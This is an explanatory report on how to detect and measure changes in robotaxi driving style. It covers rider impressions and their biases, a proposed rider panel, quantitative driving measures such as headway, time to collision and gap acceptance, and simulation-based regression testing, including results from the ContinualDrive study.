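These limits are stricter than some that engineers use. *Impact analysis of cooperative perception on the performance of automated driving*, a simulation study of roundabouts, treats any acceleration below 2 m/s² as comfortable, a level the Delft participants would have called very bad. Some of the gap may be because the participants had their eyes closed. Several said that not knowing when the next push would come was unpleasant in itself, whereas a passenger who can see a red light ahead expects the car to brake.

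The results for jerk were mixed. Twelve of the 23 participants found sharper pushes more comfortable and six found them less comfortable, probably because the sharpest pushes in the experiment were also the shortest. A rider who calls a car "jerky" may therefore be complaining about how suddenly it brakes, how hard it brakes or how long the braking lasts.

In *User evaluation of comfortable deceleration profiles for highly automated driving*, Horn, Rossner and colleagues (2024) had 36 passengers ride in a real automated car on a German test track. The car slowed for bends, speed-limit signs and stop signs in three different ways. Two of these peaked at 1.0 m/s² and the third at 1.5 m/s², a difference several times larger than the detection thresholds. The passengers rated each event immediately afterwards and found all three styles comfortable. A company could apparently make its cars brake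 50% harder within this gentle range and receive few complaints.

When passengers in that experiment had a task that took their eyes off the road, they reported feeling the car's braking less strongly, although their comfort ratings did not change. A rider who watches the road nervously in the first month and answers email in the sixth might conclude that the car has become smoother when only their attention has changed.

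### Trust over repeated rides

Much of the research on driverless taxis is about first-time passengers. *Users' Trust Evolvement in Fully Driverless Robotaxis During First Ride* (2026) follows passengers through a single trip, and the market-research firm J.D. Power added more questions about the first ride to its 2026 survey of robotaxi users. First-time passengers can't tell whether the driving style has changed, because they have no earlier rides to compare with.

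*The future of mobility-as-a-service* examined how trust carries over between automated cars and automated vehicles on the sidewalk. Of the 24 people who began with the car, twelve said in interviews that their trust grew over time. One of the twelve had complained that the car jolted when braking, and another that it approached occupied crosswalks too fast. If those two had been regular Waymo passengers, they might have told a reporter that the cars had improved.

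The closest thing to a study of regular robotaxi users comes from China. For *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, Deng and He (2026) interviewed 18 people aged 19 to 29, most of them customers of Baidu's Apollo Go service, and took 22 rides themselves while keeping a structured diary. The interviewees had taken from one to more than a hundred rides. The most experienced had worried at first that the car might run out of power or lose its signal, and relaxed when neither happened.

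That man's trust grew because he stopped expecting a breakdown, so it isn't evidence of how the car drove. Deng and He also interviewed each person only once, so interviewees had to reconstruct any change over time from memory. They note that even people who had taken many rides rarely kept a record of how their impressions varied. Nobody appears to have followed the same regular robotaxi riders for months and compared their ratings across software releases.

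### How impressions mislead

The bias these studies document best is that riders get used to the car, which mostly benefits the company. A passenger who finds close passes alarming in March may barely notice them by September, even if they have become slightly closer. Gradual changes are the easiest to miss because the rider adjusts as the car changes.

Riders remember unusual rides better than ordinary ones. In an interview that Waymo (2023) published, a customer who had taken 300 rides recalled that on ride 155 the car made a tight U-turn on a narrow hill. She also said it was almost as if she got the same vehicle every time. Both impressions may be accurate, but the other 299 rides had merged in her memory, and she might not have noticed a small change in following distance. Riders can also remember events as longer than they were. One of Deng and He's interviewees, who had last ridden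 about five months earlier, recalled her car standing still for more than 30 minutes while it let others go. Without a record, nobody can check how long it stood there.

Riders learn what to look for from news and other people's comments. InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos* quotes an online discussion in which an Austin resident claimed that the cars had become "15% more aggressive". The resident described the figure as a general observation from living in an area with many Waymos. Another commenter replied that they had come to say the same thing. They may have reached this view independently or found it easier to hold after reading the first comment. The Los Angeles columnist had also heard of Waymo's plan for assertive cars before her ride.

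Riders' expectations also affect what they notice. In Michigan Public's *Why does it feel so weird to ride in a driverless car?*, a San Francisco passenger was struck when his robotaxi signalled left at an intersection and then did not turn. He said he does this all the time himself, but "the robot should be perfect". A passenger who expects perfection will notice small lapses from a robotaxi that they would ignore in a taxi driver, and will notice fewer of them as their expectations fall.

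Riders also change where and when they travel. Jennifer Jeffries, the San Francisco passenger who started taking Waymos downtown, complained of close passes. Waymo did change its software, but some of the close passes may be due to her new destinations, because any car has to pass closer on crowded downtown streets.

Other drivers who have learned that robotaxis give way can have the same effect. Riley Rojas, the woman in InsideEVs' headline, says she goes ahead of Waymos at stop signs even when it isn't her turn, because she knows they will stop.

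Finally, people who dislike the service stop using it, so surveys of regular riders miss them. F&I and Showroom, a trade magazine, reported from a J.D. Power survey that 47% of robotaxi riders gained trust, 51% kept an already high level of trust and 2% lost it. These figures cover only people who chose to ride. Among people without robotaxi experience, J.D. Power found confidence at 20% in the general population and 34% in cities where the cars operate. The data company YipitData tracked 268 people who had taken up Waymo and found that they had been unusually heavy users of Uber, so they may also judge a ride differently from people who rarely take taxis.

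Average ratings can hide a change in driving style when the riders who dislike it leave. In an invented example, 100 riders rate the old style 4 out of 5. After an update, 70 still give it a 4 and 30 give it a 2, so the average falls to 3.4. If 20 of the 30 unhappy riders quit, the average rises to 3.75, and if all 30 quit, it returns to 4.0, even though the car still drives in the new style. Riders can also give up only some trips, as Doug Fulop did when he stopped taking Waymos at night, and still rate their daytime rides highly.

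### What a rider can add to the sensors

Despite these weaknesses, passengers notice things that don't show up in a recording of the car's motion. For example, a car can pass close to a cyclist at a steady speed with almost no acceleration or jerk, and without breaking the law. The car's sensors record the distance, but the passenger and the cyclist are best placed to judge whether it was alarming.

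Manners are even harder to judge from a log. One of Deng and He's interviewees expected his robotaxi to be conservative and was shocked when it suddenly cut in. Another said that human drivers flash their lights to say thanks or give a short honk after merging, but robotaxis do neither. A merge without such a courtesy can be legal and smooth but still annoy the driver behind.

The same movement can also mean different things to different people. Ryan Powell, Waymo's head of design and customer research, told Michigan Public that the company's cars may nudge forward at an intersection to signal that they are about to turn. An engineer can count those nudges and measure them to the centimetre, but would have to ask pedestrians whether they take them as useful information or as a threat. A passenger can at least report seeing a pedestrian step back.

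Riders are therefore most useful for identifying which manoeuvres to measure. If several of them independently say that the cars have started passing parked vans too closely, an engineer can extract every pass of a parked van from the logs and check whether the distances have shrunk, so the riders don't have to estimate the distance correctly.

### One rider against five hundred

Even a rider with a perfect memory and no biases would struggle to tell that a car drives differently, because uncomfortable events are rare. In an invented example, an update raises the chance of an uncomfortably close pass on any ride from 5% to 8%. Someone who takes 40 rides on each version would have an average of 2 close passes before the update and 3.2 after it. The chance of having three or more is about 0.32 on the old version and 0.63 on the new one, so three close passes in 40 rides would not be unusual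 on either.

About 62% of riders in this position would count more close passes after the update than before it, but 39% would do so by chance even if the update had changed nothing. A rider who says "it happens more often now" is therefore giving weak evidence that the update changed how the car drives.

Among 500 such riders, the totals are about 1,000 close passes before and 1,600 after. Chance would typically shift the gap between these totals by only about 50, so a gap of 600 is unmistakable. This assumes that the riders' experiences are independent and that everyone reports close passes by the same standard throughout.

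The second assumption is the weak one. Adding more riders averages out chance differences between them, but not a bias they share. If a widely read article makes all 500 more watchful, they could report 1,600 close passes even though the car's behaviour has not changed.

### How to run a rider panel

A rider panel is a group of people who rate rides repeatedly under controlled conditions. A robotaxi company could run one fairly easily, because it decides which software release each car runs. The procedure has to deal with each of the biases above.

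1. Recruit people who will stay for the whole period, and include some who rarely use robotaxis or dislike them. Comparing each person with their own earlier ratings removes most of the difference between fussy and tolerant raters.
2. Fix a few routes, with set directions and times of day. Include the places where style shows, such as a four-way stop, a busy crosswalk and a street with double-parked vans.
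3. Have everyone ride on the old version first, to establish how each person rates it. Then assign half of them at random to the new version and keep the other half on the old one as a comparison group.
4. Hide the version from the riders and from whoever asks the questions, because staff who know it can give it away.
5. Collect the ratings within minutes of the end of the ride, before memory picks out the striking parts.
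6. Record the weather and traffic, and what the passenger was doing. Deng and He's diary form, which also covers mood, seat, company and number of previous rides, would serve with little alteration.
7. Keep a record of everyone who drops out, with their last ratings and their reasons.

The questions should be about particular events. *A cross-country comparison of user experience of public autonomous transport* cites a survey of 957 passengers on a Swiss automated shuttle who rated its comfort and safety very positively, even though riders also described sudden braking. A panel survey that asks only for an overall score could miss a doubling of sudden stops. Better questions are "Did the car pass anyone or anything closer than you would have liked, and where?" and "Did it wait at a point where you would have gone?" One general rating can follow, as long as its wording never changes. In *How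 Can I Trust You?*, a simulator study, participants rated their trust aloud, from 1 to 7, eight times per drive.

The comparison group shows how much riders' opinions would have changed without the update. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that reports of close passes rise from 5% to 8% of rides in the group on the new version, and from 5% to 6% in the group on the old one. News coverage or heavier traffic may explain the one-point rise that both groups share, so only the other two percentage points estimate the effect of the new version.

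A company gets a more precise comparison if its panel members ride in both versions on the same afternoon, but half of them should ride in the new one first. Lilljebjörn and colleagues found that the second of two equal sensations tends to feel stronger, so if everyone rode in the new version last, this effect could be mistaken for a difference between the versions.

A panel could also check whether its raters have changed by having them rate the same recorded drive at the start and the end. *Using Smartbands, Pupillometry and Body Motion to Detect Discomfort in Automated Driving* brought 40 people back to a simulator after about two months to repeat a recorded drive in which their car came within 4.2 metres of a truck three times. They pressed a lever to show how uncomfortable they felt. If panel members rate the recording more kindly the second time, they have grown used to it, and the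 organisers should expect their road ratings to become kinder for the same reason.

Researchers need to account for dropouts in the analysis as well as record them. A simple check is to calculate the result twice, once using only the people who finished and once including the dropouts, with each one's last rating carried forward. If the two results differ, the dropouts should be treated as part of the finding, especially when more people left the group on the new version.

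At the rates in the earlier example, 60 riders in each group, each taking 40 rides before the update and 40 after, would produce a gap about three times as large as chance usually would. But at three rides a week, 40 rides take about three months, and the company may have replaced the release by then. With 240 riders in each group, each rider would need only ten rides before the update and ten after to give the same total number of rides, and each set of ten would take less than a month.

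In a panel for Tesla's supervised system, the ratings should come from a passenger who does not know the software version, because the owner knows it and supervises the driving. The organisers would also have to log every time the owner braked, steered or changed the speed profile, because the passenger's ratings of those moments would partly reflect the owner's driving.

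## Turning driving style into numbers

Riders may notice that a manoeuvre seems to have changed, but engineers need numbers to compare. "More aggressive" may mean that a car brakes harder, follows more closely or takes shorter gaps, and any of these can change without the others. The table defines ten measures that cover most complaints about style. In the formulas, v is the car's speed and d is the distance from its front bumper to the vehicle ahead.

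| Measure | Formula | Unit | What a bolder style would feel like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longitudinal acceleration | change in v ÷ time taken | m/s² | A harder push into the seat or against the belt |
| Lateral acceleration | v² ÷ radius of the bend | m/s² | A stronger sideways pull in turns |
| Jerk | change in acceleration ÷ time taken | m/s³ | Lurches when the car brakes or pulls away |
| Time headway | d ÷ v | s | The car ahead looks too near |
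| Time to collision | d ÷ (v − speed of the vehicle ahead) | s | Late braking when catching up with slower traffic |
| Post-encroachment time | moment the second road user enters a shared space − moment the first leaves it | s | Crossing just ahead of someone or just behind them |
| Passing clearance | smallest sideways distance to the person or object | m | Parked cars and cyclists slide by close to the window |
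| Lowest speed at a stop sign | minimum of v between reaching the front of the queue and entering the junction | m/s | A slow roll instead of a halt |
| Delay after a pedestrian | moment the car moves − moment the pedestrian clears the lane | s | The car sets off at the pedestrian's heels |
| Lane changes per mile | lane changes ÷ miles driven | per mile | More weaving |

Shifts towards caution also matter. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) argues that leaving very wide margins slows traffic, and that a car may be hit from behind if it brakes earlier or harder than other drivers expect.

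### Acceleration and jerk

Hard braking may reflect the car's driving style or be the right response to a driver who cut in, and an average over all braking mixes the two. Planned stops, such as those for a stop sign detected from far away, are a better guide to style because the car had enough room to brake in different ways.

Lateral acceleration rises with the square of speed, so taking a bend 10% faster along the same path increases it by 21%. But a car can reduce lateral acceleration by cutting the corner, which makes its path less curved. A passenger would feel a smoother turn, but the car would pass closer to the kerb or to oncoming traffic.

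Jerk is the hardest of the ten to measure, because the calculation magnifies small errors in position. If there are ten position readings a second, each typically wrong by one centimetre, calculating jerk by simple subtraction produces false values of around 45 m/s³, while passengers can detect a change of about 1 m/s³. Engineers therefore smooth the data, but too much smoothing removes real lurches along with the false ones.

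Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, raise this problem with a large set of driving clips that Waymo published for researchers. Waymo's processing estimates a vehicle's position at each moment using readings from both before and after it. This produces clean tracks but flattens abrupt braking and start-up delays. Comparing the jerk of two software versions therefore requires the same sensors, sampling rate and smoothing for both.

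### Headway, collision times and clearance

Time headway is how long the car would take to reach the present position of the vehicle ahead. It suits steady driving at normal speeds but is misleading in a traffic jam, where a car creeping at 1 m/s, 3 metres behind another, has a headway of 3 seconds, which driving manuals recommend. Headway also drops whenever another driver cuts in, so engineers should leave out the next few seconds or analyse them separately. Some studies measure from front bumper to front bumper, which adds half a second at 10 m/s if the vehicle ahead is 5 metres long.

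Traffic engineers devised time to collision and post-encroachment time to study near misses, because crashes are too rare and random to wait for, as *How good are deep learning methods for automated road safety analysis* (2025) explains. *HERMES* (2026), a study of conflicts at junctions, traces the two measures to papers from 1972 and 1984.

Time to collision assumes that both road users keep their present speed and direction. It has no value when the car is not catching up with the one ahead, so it misses tailgating at a matching speed. Simple versions can also raise false alarms. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, simulated encounters with cars that strayed over from the oncoming lane. In 20 runs the two cars passed side by side without touching, but the time to collision still fell to 0.09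 seconds or less because the calculation ignored the sideways distance between them. The scoring system classed all 20 runs as aggressive.

Post-encroachment time needs no such prediction. If a pedestrian leaves the car's path at 10.0 seconds and the car enters that spot at 11.4 seconds, the value is 1.4 seconds. When one car follows another, post-encroachment time is the same as headway, as *Integrating Naturalistic Insights in Objective Multi-Vehicle Safety Framework* (2024) points out. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) notes that it can be calculated only once the encounter is over, which is too late for a warning. This doesn't matter when comparing two versions of the software afterwards.

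The measure's weakness is that it leaves out pedestrians who give way to the car. *Evaluating Pedestrian Risks in Shared Spaces Through Autonomous Vehicle Experiments* (2025) could calculate it only when a participant crossed in front of the vehicle. If a more assertive robotaxi makes more pedestrians wait at the kerb, the closest crossings may disappear from the data and the average may improve. Engineers should therefore also count how often the car goes first.

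Passing clearance is hard to interpret without the speed, the type of object and the width of the street. A one-metre gap is ordinary when passing a parked van at walking pace but frightening when passing a cyclist at 30 miles per hour.

Liu and colleagues sort such measurements into five bands, from aggressive to ultra-conservative. Their normal band covers a headway of 0.9 to 2.2 seconds, a post-encroachment time of 1.5 to 2 seconds, and a clearance of 1.5 to 2 metres from a pedestrian. Some limits come from law or from observations of human drivers, while others are the team's engineering judgement. The bands are useful for describing a car but too coarse for detecting drift. A driving policy could cut its headway from 2.1 seconds to 1.0, more than halving the following distance at the same speed, and stay in the normal band.

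### Stop signs, pedestrians and lane changes

The lowest speed at a stop sign depends on where the measurement begins. A car may halt behind another vehicle 10 metres back and then roll over the line, so only its speed after it reaches the front of the queue should count. Recorded speeds are rarely exactly zero, so the analyst has to choose a cut-off for a full stop, such as 0.1 m/s, and use it throughout. The lowest speed also doesn't show whether the car stopped in the middle of the crosswalk.

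The delay after a pedestrian crosses is hard to measure because analysts must decide when the person has cleared the lane. A car 2 metres wide, centred in a lane 3.8 metres wide, has 0.9 metres on each side. Someone walking at 1.3 m/s takes 0.7 seconds to cross that strip, so two analysts can differ by that much if one starts timing when the person passes the car's side and the other when the person leaves the lane. The delay is negative if the car moves before the person is clear, as in the rolling start that William Riggs saw in San Francisco. A second pedestrian or a request for remote assistance can lengthen the delay without any change in driving style.

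Lane changes per mile depend heavily on the route. Trips with many turns and streets full of double-parked vans require more of them. Lane changes that the route requires should be counted separately from those the car makes to pass slower traffic, since only the latter indicate much about how impatiently it drives.

### Counting per opportunity

Lane changes per mile, like every per-mile rate, can rise or fall because the number of opportunities changes, even if the car's behaviour stays the same. In an invented example, a car rolls through 1 in every 100 stop signs. In a district with four signs per mile, it makes 40 rolling stops per 1,000 miles. If the company then adds freeway service and the average falls to one sign per mile, the figure drops to 10, which looks like a large improvement even though the car still rolls through 1 sign in 100.

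The rate of rolling stops per stop sign would have stayed at 1%. Violations involving school buses should likewise be counted per encounter with a bus that has stopped and is flashing its red lights. School closures would lower violations per mile every summer, but not violations per encounter. However, a summer with only four encounters would provide almost no evidence about the software.

Counts of driving events can mislead if they ignore how many opportunities there were for each event. In *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, a study of Waymo's data, Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) found 706 cases of human drivers cutting in front of a Waymo and 3,172 of human drivers cutting in front of each other. They suggest that the difference fits with Waymos keeping longer following gaps, which on average would provide fewer chances to cut in. But each clip contains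 one Waymo, while every other vehicle within 75 metres could count as a target. If there were more than about 4.5 such vehicles per clip, drivers cut in front of each Waymo more often than in front of each human-driven car.

The driving policy can also change which opportunities the car encounters. If a new release avoids difficult left turns by choosing other routes, the remaining left turns will be easier, and the car will appear better at them even if it hasn't improved.

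### Why averages are not enough

An average can stay the same while the worst moments of a journey get worse. In an invented example, a car's headways follow a bell curve with an average of 1.8 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.3 seconds. About 0.13% of them are below 0.9 seconds, which German traffic law treats as dangerously close, according to Liu and colleagues. A new release keeps the average at 1.8 seconds but raises the standard deviation to 0.45, so 2.3% of headways are now below 0.9 seconds, about 17 times as many.

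The median and the tail can even differ in opposite directions. Alhuraish and colleagues found that drivers cutting in front of a Waymo left a median gap of 7.58 metres, compared with 9.57 metres in front of human drivers. By that measure, people treated Waymos more aggressively. But only 9.1% of the gaps in front of Waymos were under 5 metres, compared with 14.4% in front of human drivers.

Liu and colleagues ran Autoware, an open-source driving system, through 150 simulated encounters with a pedestrian at a crosswalk. In 140 of them, the car reached the point where their paths crossed at least 2 seconds after the pedestrian had left it, which most riders would call timid. In six, the gap was under a second. The average gap would be long and would hide these six runs, which a pedestrian would complain about.

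A useful report therefore gives the median, a percentile at each end and the share of cases beyond a fixed limit, separately for each measure. The study's summary gives each run a single label based on its least cautious measurement, which puts 71% of the same 150 runs in the two most conservative bands instead of 93%.

### Gap acceptance worked through

A car turning left across traffic has to choose a gap between oncoming cars. Let g be the length of the gap in seconds, from one car passing the crossing point to the next one arriving. A common model for the probability of taking it is

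P(g) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(g − m)/s))

Here m is the gap that the car takes half the time, and s describes how consistent the car is. When s is very small, the car takes nearly every gap longer than m and almost none that are shorter. When s is larger, it takes some short gaps and does not take some long ones.

As an invented example, suppose s is 0.5 seconds and an update lowers m from 6.0 to 5.2 seconds. For a gap of 5.5 seconds, the old version gives (5.5 − 6.0)/0.5 = −1, so P = 1/(1 + e) ≈ 0.27. The new version gives (5.5 − 5.2)/0.5 = 0.6, so P = 1/(1 + e^−0.6) ≈ 0.65. P changes by different amounts for other gaps.

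| Gap | Chance of taking it, old version | Chance of taking it, new version |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 s | 2% | 8% |
| 5.0 s | 12% | 40% |
| 5.5 s | 27% | 65% |
| 6.0 s | 50% | 83% |
| 7.0 s | 88% | 97% |

A passenger would mostly notice the changes in the middle rows. If every gap in the traffic lasted 5.5 seconds and the car judged each one independently, it would refuse an average of 2.7 gaps before going on the old version and 0.55 on the new one. The average wait would fall from about 15 seconds to 3. Real software may well refuse the same gap every time, which would make the wait longer. A safety engineer would look at the top row, because the car now takes more than four times as many of the shortest gaps.

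The two parameters also distinguish between kinds of change. If m stays at 6.0 and s doubles to 1.0, the car still takes half of all 6-second gaps, but its chance of taking a 4-second gap rises from 2% to 12%. An engineer who tracked only m would miss this change, even though it is worse for short gaps than the update in the table.

To estimate m and s, an engineer lists every gap the car met at one kind of turn, marks each as taken or refused, and fits the curve by logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes. *A probabilistic model for pedestrian gap acceptance behavior at uncontrolled midblock crosswalks* (2021) applied this method to pedestrians crossing a road. Its coefficient for the gap was 1.999, which gives an s of about 0.5 if the gap is in seconds.

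Estimating m requires data on refused gaps as well as accepted ones. *Situation-Aware Left-Turning Connected and Automated Vehicle Operation at Signalized Intersections* (2019) cites 1,573 observations of Californian drivers turning left, in which the median accepted gap was 6 seconds. That median depends partly on the gaps that traffic offered, so it can't be taken as m for human drivers. For example, the new version above, with m at 5.2, would accept gaps averaging 5.8 seconds on a busy road that offers equal numbers of 4-second and 6-second gaps. On a quieter road that offers equal numbers of 6-second and 8-second gaps, the average would be 7.1 seconds. Judged by accepted gaps alone, the same software would look more cautious on the quieter road simply because there was less traffic.

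### Published measurements of automated driving

Only one of the published studies found for this report compares Waymo's driving at two dates. Zhang and colleagues compared clips Waymo had released, which mostly show its cars before 2021, with footage of driverless Waymos that a helicopter crew filmed in and around Phoenix in January 2023. After a light turned green, the 2023 cars waiting behind a human driver crossed about 2 seconds after that driver, quicker than in any of the 169 comparable cases in the older clips. The 2023 cars also braked more sharply and kept shorter headways than the older data would suggest.

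The Phoenix footage contained only seven such starts, along with 38 stops behind another vehicle and 13 lane changes. The statistical test for the stops shuffled 29,450 distances between pairs of stops as though they were independent. All of those distances involve the same 38 stops in Phoenix, so the reported p-value of less than 0.0001 overstates the certainty.

Zhang and colleagues say they cannot separate a change in driving policy from differences in city, traffic and data processing. As a partial check, the headways of human drivers at green lights did not differ detectably between the two datasets, which suggests a real change in the robotaxis. But human drivers in Waymo's clips also started more slowly than those in an earlier American camera study. The average headway for the second car in the queue was 2.89 seconds, compared with 2.31 in the earlier study, so Waymo's processing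 may have made everyone look slower. The robotaxis probably did become quicker to start between the two dates, but by an uncertain amount. Both dates are before the assertive driving that riders described in 2025.

Alhuraish and colleagues published their study in 2026, but it uses the same older clips. It also measures how other people drive around Waymos, which helps in interpreting the cars' style but does not describe it. Most of the drivers who cut in were going faster than the Waymo, so the gap was usually widening, and a distance of 7.6 metres was less alarming than it sounds. Time to collision had a value in only 61 of the 706 cases. One published figure also looks wrong. The median smallest distance during the manoeuvre is given as 12.10 metres, which is larger than the median at the moment of entry. This is impossible if both are bumper-to-bumper distances, as the paper states.

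The most detailed figures from 2026 are for Autoware in Liu and colleagues' simulator. Following another car at a steady speed, it kept a median headway of 8.51 seconds, about four times the top of the normal band. When the car ahead pulled away, it took a median of 2.0 seconds to follow, and it stopped about 7.5 metres behind a stationary vehicle. A passenger would find this extremely timid. But it also hit the pedestrian in 79% of runs in which someone stepped into the road away from a crosswalk, and it passed only 6 of the 14 kinds of test. Timid driving is therefore not evidence of safe driving, and a single score for aggressiveness would hide this combination of results.

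Autoware's results are not a substitute for a commercial robotaxi's. Liu and colleagues bypassed Autoware's perception software and fed it exact positions, and they acknowledge that its performance may not match Waymo's. They also tested a Tesla running Full Self-Driving 12.5.5 in ten cases on a test track. It passed them all, but ten cases are too few to describe a driving style.

### From complaints to measures

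electrive's *El estilo de conducción de Waymo da un giro* (2025), a trade-press article, relays reports from passengers that Waymos hesitate less, steer round obstacles more closely and overtake more quickly. The table pairs these and other common complaints, including the one that Marc Schreiber made to Bindley about a crosswalk, with a measure, the right denominator and the circumstances to record.

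| Complaint | Measure | Count it per | Also record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets off as soon as a pedestrian has passed | Delay after the pedestrian clears the lane | Pedestrian crossing in front | Other people still crossing |
| Hesitates less before turning | m and s of the gap curve | Gap offered, taken or refused | Speed of oncoming traffic |
| Passes too close | Passing clearance | Object passed, by type | Speed and street width |
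| Overtakes sooner | Lane changes made to get past traffic | Slow or stopped vehicle met | Space in the next lane |
| Rolls through stop signs | Lowest speed at the sign | Stop sign reached | Where the car stopped |
| Follows too closely | Share of headways under 0.9 s | Minute spent following | Recent cut-ins |
| Brakes jerkily | Highest jerk and number of brake applications | Planned stop | Sampling rate and smoothing |

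## Comparing a new version with the old one before release

Once engineers have chosen their measures, they can apply them to a new version before any passenger rides in it. A simulator lets them put two versions in exactly the same traffic, which never happens on the road. In regression testing, engineers run the old and new versions through the same situations and look for anything the new one does worse.

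### From a scenario set to a decision

The comparison begins with a fixed set of scenarios, which are short, fully described traffic situations, such as a van double-parked on a narrow street with a cyclist approaching. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes this step for crash avoidance. Waymo's engineers run the candidate release through every scenario on a virtual test platform and record which scenarios they carried over from earlier releases and which they created for new driving conditions. This record helps them check whether a score rose between releases only because the newer scenarios were easier.

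Known failures belong in the test set, but a single recorded failure makes a weak test. A new version may avoid that exact crash but still crash in the rain, or when the other car starts two metres further back. *Bug2Scenario* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that turns one simulated failure into a family of tests. The tool extracts the cause, such as two conflicting routes, and a language model proposes changes to the weather, routes and road users. Fixed rules then build the new scenarios. An engineer could treat a complaint about driving style in the same way. For example, if the complaint is that the car passed a cyclist in a startling way, the engineer could vary the street width and the cyclist's speed.

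The engineers then run both versions on every scenario, with the same simulator and settings, and compare the two versions scenario by scenario. The table shows five invented results.

| Scenario | Old version | New version | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-way stop, both cars arrive together | Waits | Goes first | None, if the company intended it |
| Parked van, cyclist approaching | Passes the cyclist at 1.3 m | Passes at 0.9 m | Inspect |
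| Pedestrian leaving the crosswalk | Moves 0.8 s after the lane is clear | Moves 0.2 s before | Inspect |
| Left turn, 5-second gap | Refuses the gap | Refuses the gap | None |
| Planned stop at a red light | Brakes at 2.4 m/s² | Brakes at 1.6 m/s² | Check that it still stops at the line |

Neither version hits anything, so a test that counted only collisions would call them equal.

Next, people watch the cases that changed most, along with a random sample of the rest, and sort them into intended changes, harmless changes and regressions. They can then approve the new version, restrict where it drives, or send it back for repair. Setting limits on acceptable change before anyone sees the results helps, because a team with a deadline may otherwise persuade itself that a 9% shift was acceptable. Waymo sets the targets for its safety criteria before each evaluation cycle, according to Favarò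 and colleagues.

Testing against a set of scenarios can miss problems in situations that the set omits or simulates inaccurately. The release that mishandled stopped school buses in 2025 had passed pre-release testing.

### Why replaying a recorded drive is not enough

The easiest test to run is an open-loop one. Engineers feed the new policy a recorded drive and, at each moment, compare the path it plans with the path the recorded car took. The car never follows the planned path, so the test doesn't show how the policy would drive in the situations its own choices would create. A plan can also score badly because it differs from the recorded path, even when it is just as good.

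Engineers can instead let the new policy drive a simulated car while other road users move as they did in the recording. This is a closed-loop test because the car's actions change its position and therefore what it faces next, but the other road users cannot respond to it.

Replay is least reliable for the changes that riders describe as assertive or timid, because the recorded drivers can't react to the new version. Suppose that in the recording the robotaxi waited at a four-way stop and a driver on the left went first. If the new version goes first, the recorded driver still sets off on schedule and hits it, although a real driver would probably have seen the robotaxi moving and waited. Conversely, if the recorded robotaxi pulled out and a driver behind it braked, that driver still slows down when a more timid new version waits, giving it an easier gap than it would get on a real road.

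Replay does have an advantage. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) used reactive road users to train its model but replayed recordings to test it, on the grounds that results from reactive tests would also depend on how accurately the traffic was simulated. Replay makes sense where the new version stays close to the recorded path, but it fails at the four-way stop, where the engineer mainly needs to know how the other driver responds.

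### The simulated people around the car

For simulated traffic to respond to the robotaxi, engineers have to model the other road users. A common choice is the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that makes each vehicle approach a target speed while keeping a gap to the one ahead. These vehicles respond when the robotaxi pulls in front of them, but they do not negotiate over who goes first. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced them with vehicles controlled by learned models in a public driving benchmark and scored the same planners with both kinds of traffic to see how much the choice affects the results.

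Simulated road users that learn by imitating recordings become less reliable as the robotaxi's behaviour departs from what the recordings contain. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) tests whether simulated vehicles still respond sensibly when this happens. It argues that popular tests, such as the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, mainly measure how realistic traffic looks when one model controls all the vehicles, not how well that traffic responds to a vehicle the model doesn't control.

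The behaviour of simulated drivers could bias a comparison of driving styles. If they always give way, a bolder version will finish its trips sooner with no extra collisions, and engineers will conclude that boldness has no downside. If they learned from years of recordings in which robotaxis gave way, they may expect to go first, which would make the same version look dangerous.

The way a simulator draws vehicles can also affect results when the policy works from camera images. In *RECAST* (2026), the same planner avoided collisions in 22.2% of runs with an older method of drawing the surrounding vehicles and in 63.0% with a newer one, against identical backgrounds. The older method drew vehicles with missing or distorted surfaces when the camera saw them from a new angle, and the planner reacted to those images. A company that upgraded its simulator between testing the old version and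 the new one could mistake such a jump for better driving. Both versions have to run on the same simulator, even if that means running the old version again.

### ContinualDrive: 24 sequences of updates

The most direct public test of how updates affect a driving policy is in *ContinualDrive* (November 2026). Li, Mao and colleagues used two learned planners, PlanTF and Diffusion Planner, and treated a starting version of each as the one in service. They updated it in seven steps and checked whether the result drove better than the starting version.

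Both planners receive a description of nearby objects and produce a path, so the experiment leaves out perception. Each step trained the planner on one group of recorded human driving. The groups had labels such as following a lead vehicle, waiting for a pedestrian, and standing still. The team compared four ways of updating:

- retraining all the weights
- training only small added layers, called adapters, and freezing the rest
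- training adapters while mixing in some examples from earlier groups
- training adapters while restricting each change so that it disturbs earlier learning less

The paper calls the method that mixes in earlier examples "replay", but "rehearsal" is clearer here because "replay" could also mean replaying a drive in a test. Each method ran on each planner three times, twice with the groups in one order and once in reverse, for a total of 24 runs.

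After the last step, the team put each planner through 56 closed-loop scenarios of 20 seconds. A planner passed a scenario if it caused no collision, stayed on the drivable area, drove in the right direction and made at least a minimum amount of progress. It also received an overall score between 0 and 1.

The final PlanTF beat the starting version in 6 of 12 runs on the open-loop measure, which is the average distance between the planned and recorded paths, but its closed-loop score was lower in all 12. In the main run with rehearsal, for example, the average distance shrank from 3.56 to 3.03 metres, while the closed-loop score fell from 0.528 to 0.454. That fall is within the margin of error for a single run, but the score fell in every run.

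The team also tried two release rules under which any update with a smaller open-loop error passed. Seven of the 12 PlanTF runs would have passed at least one of them. All seven scored below the starting version in closed loop, three by more than the margin of error. Open-loop error still ranked the PlanTF runs in roughly the same order as the closed-loop score and exposed the updates that had gone badly wrong. The team advises using it as a warning sign and basing the release decision on the closed-loop result.

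### Lost and gained scenarios

The table shows the results of the main run for each method. "Lost" counts scenarios that the starting version passed and the final one failed, and "gained" counts the reverse.

| Planner and method | Closed-loop score, start to finish | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF, all weights | 0.528 to 0.258 | 19 | 4 |
| PlanTF, adapters | 0.528 to 0.378 | 12 | 4 |
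| PlanTF, adapters with rehearsal | 0.528 to 0.454 | 9 | 5 |
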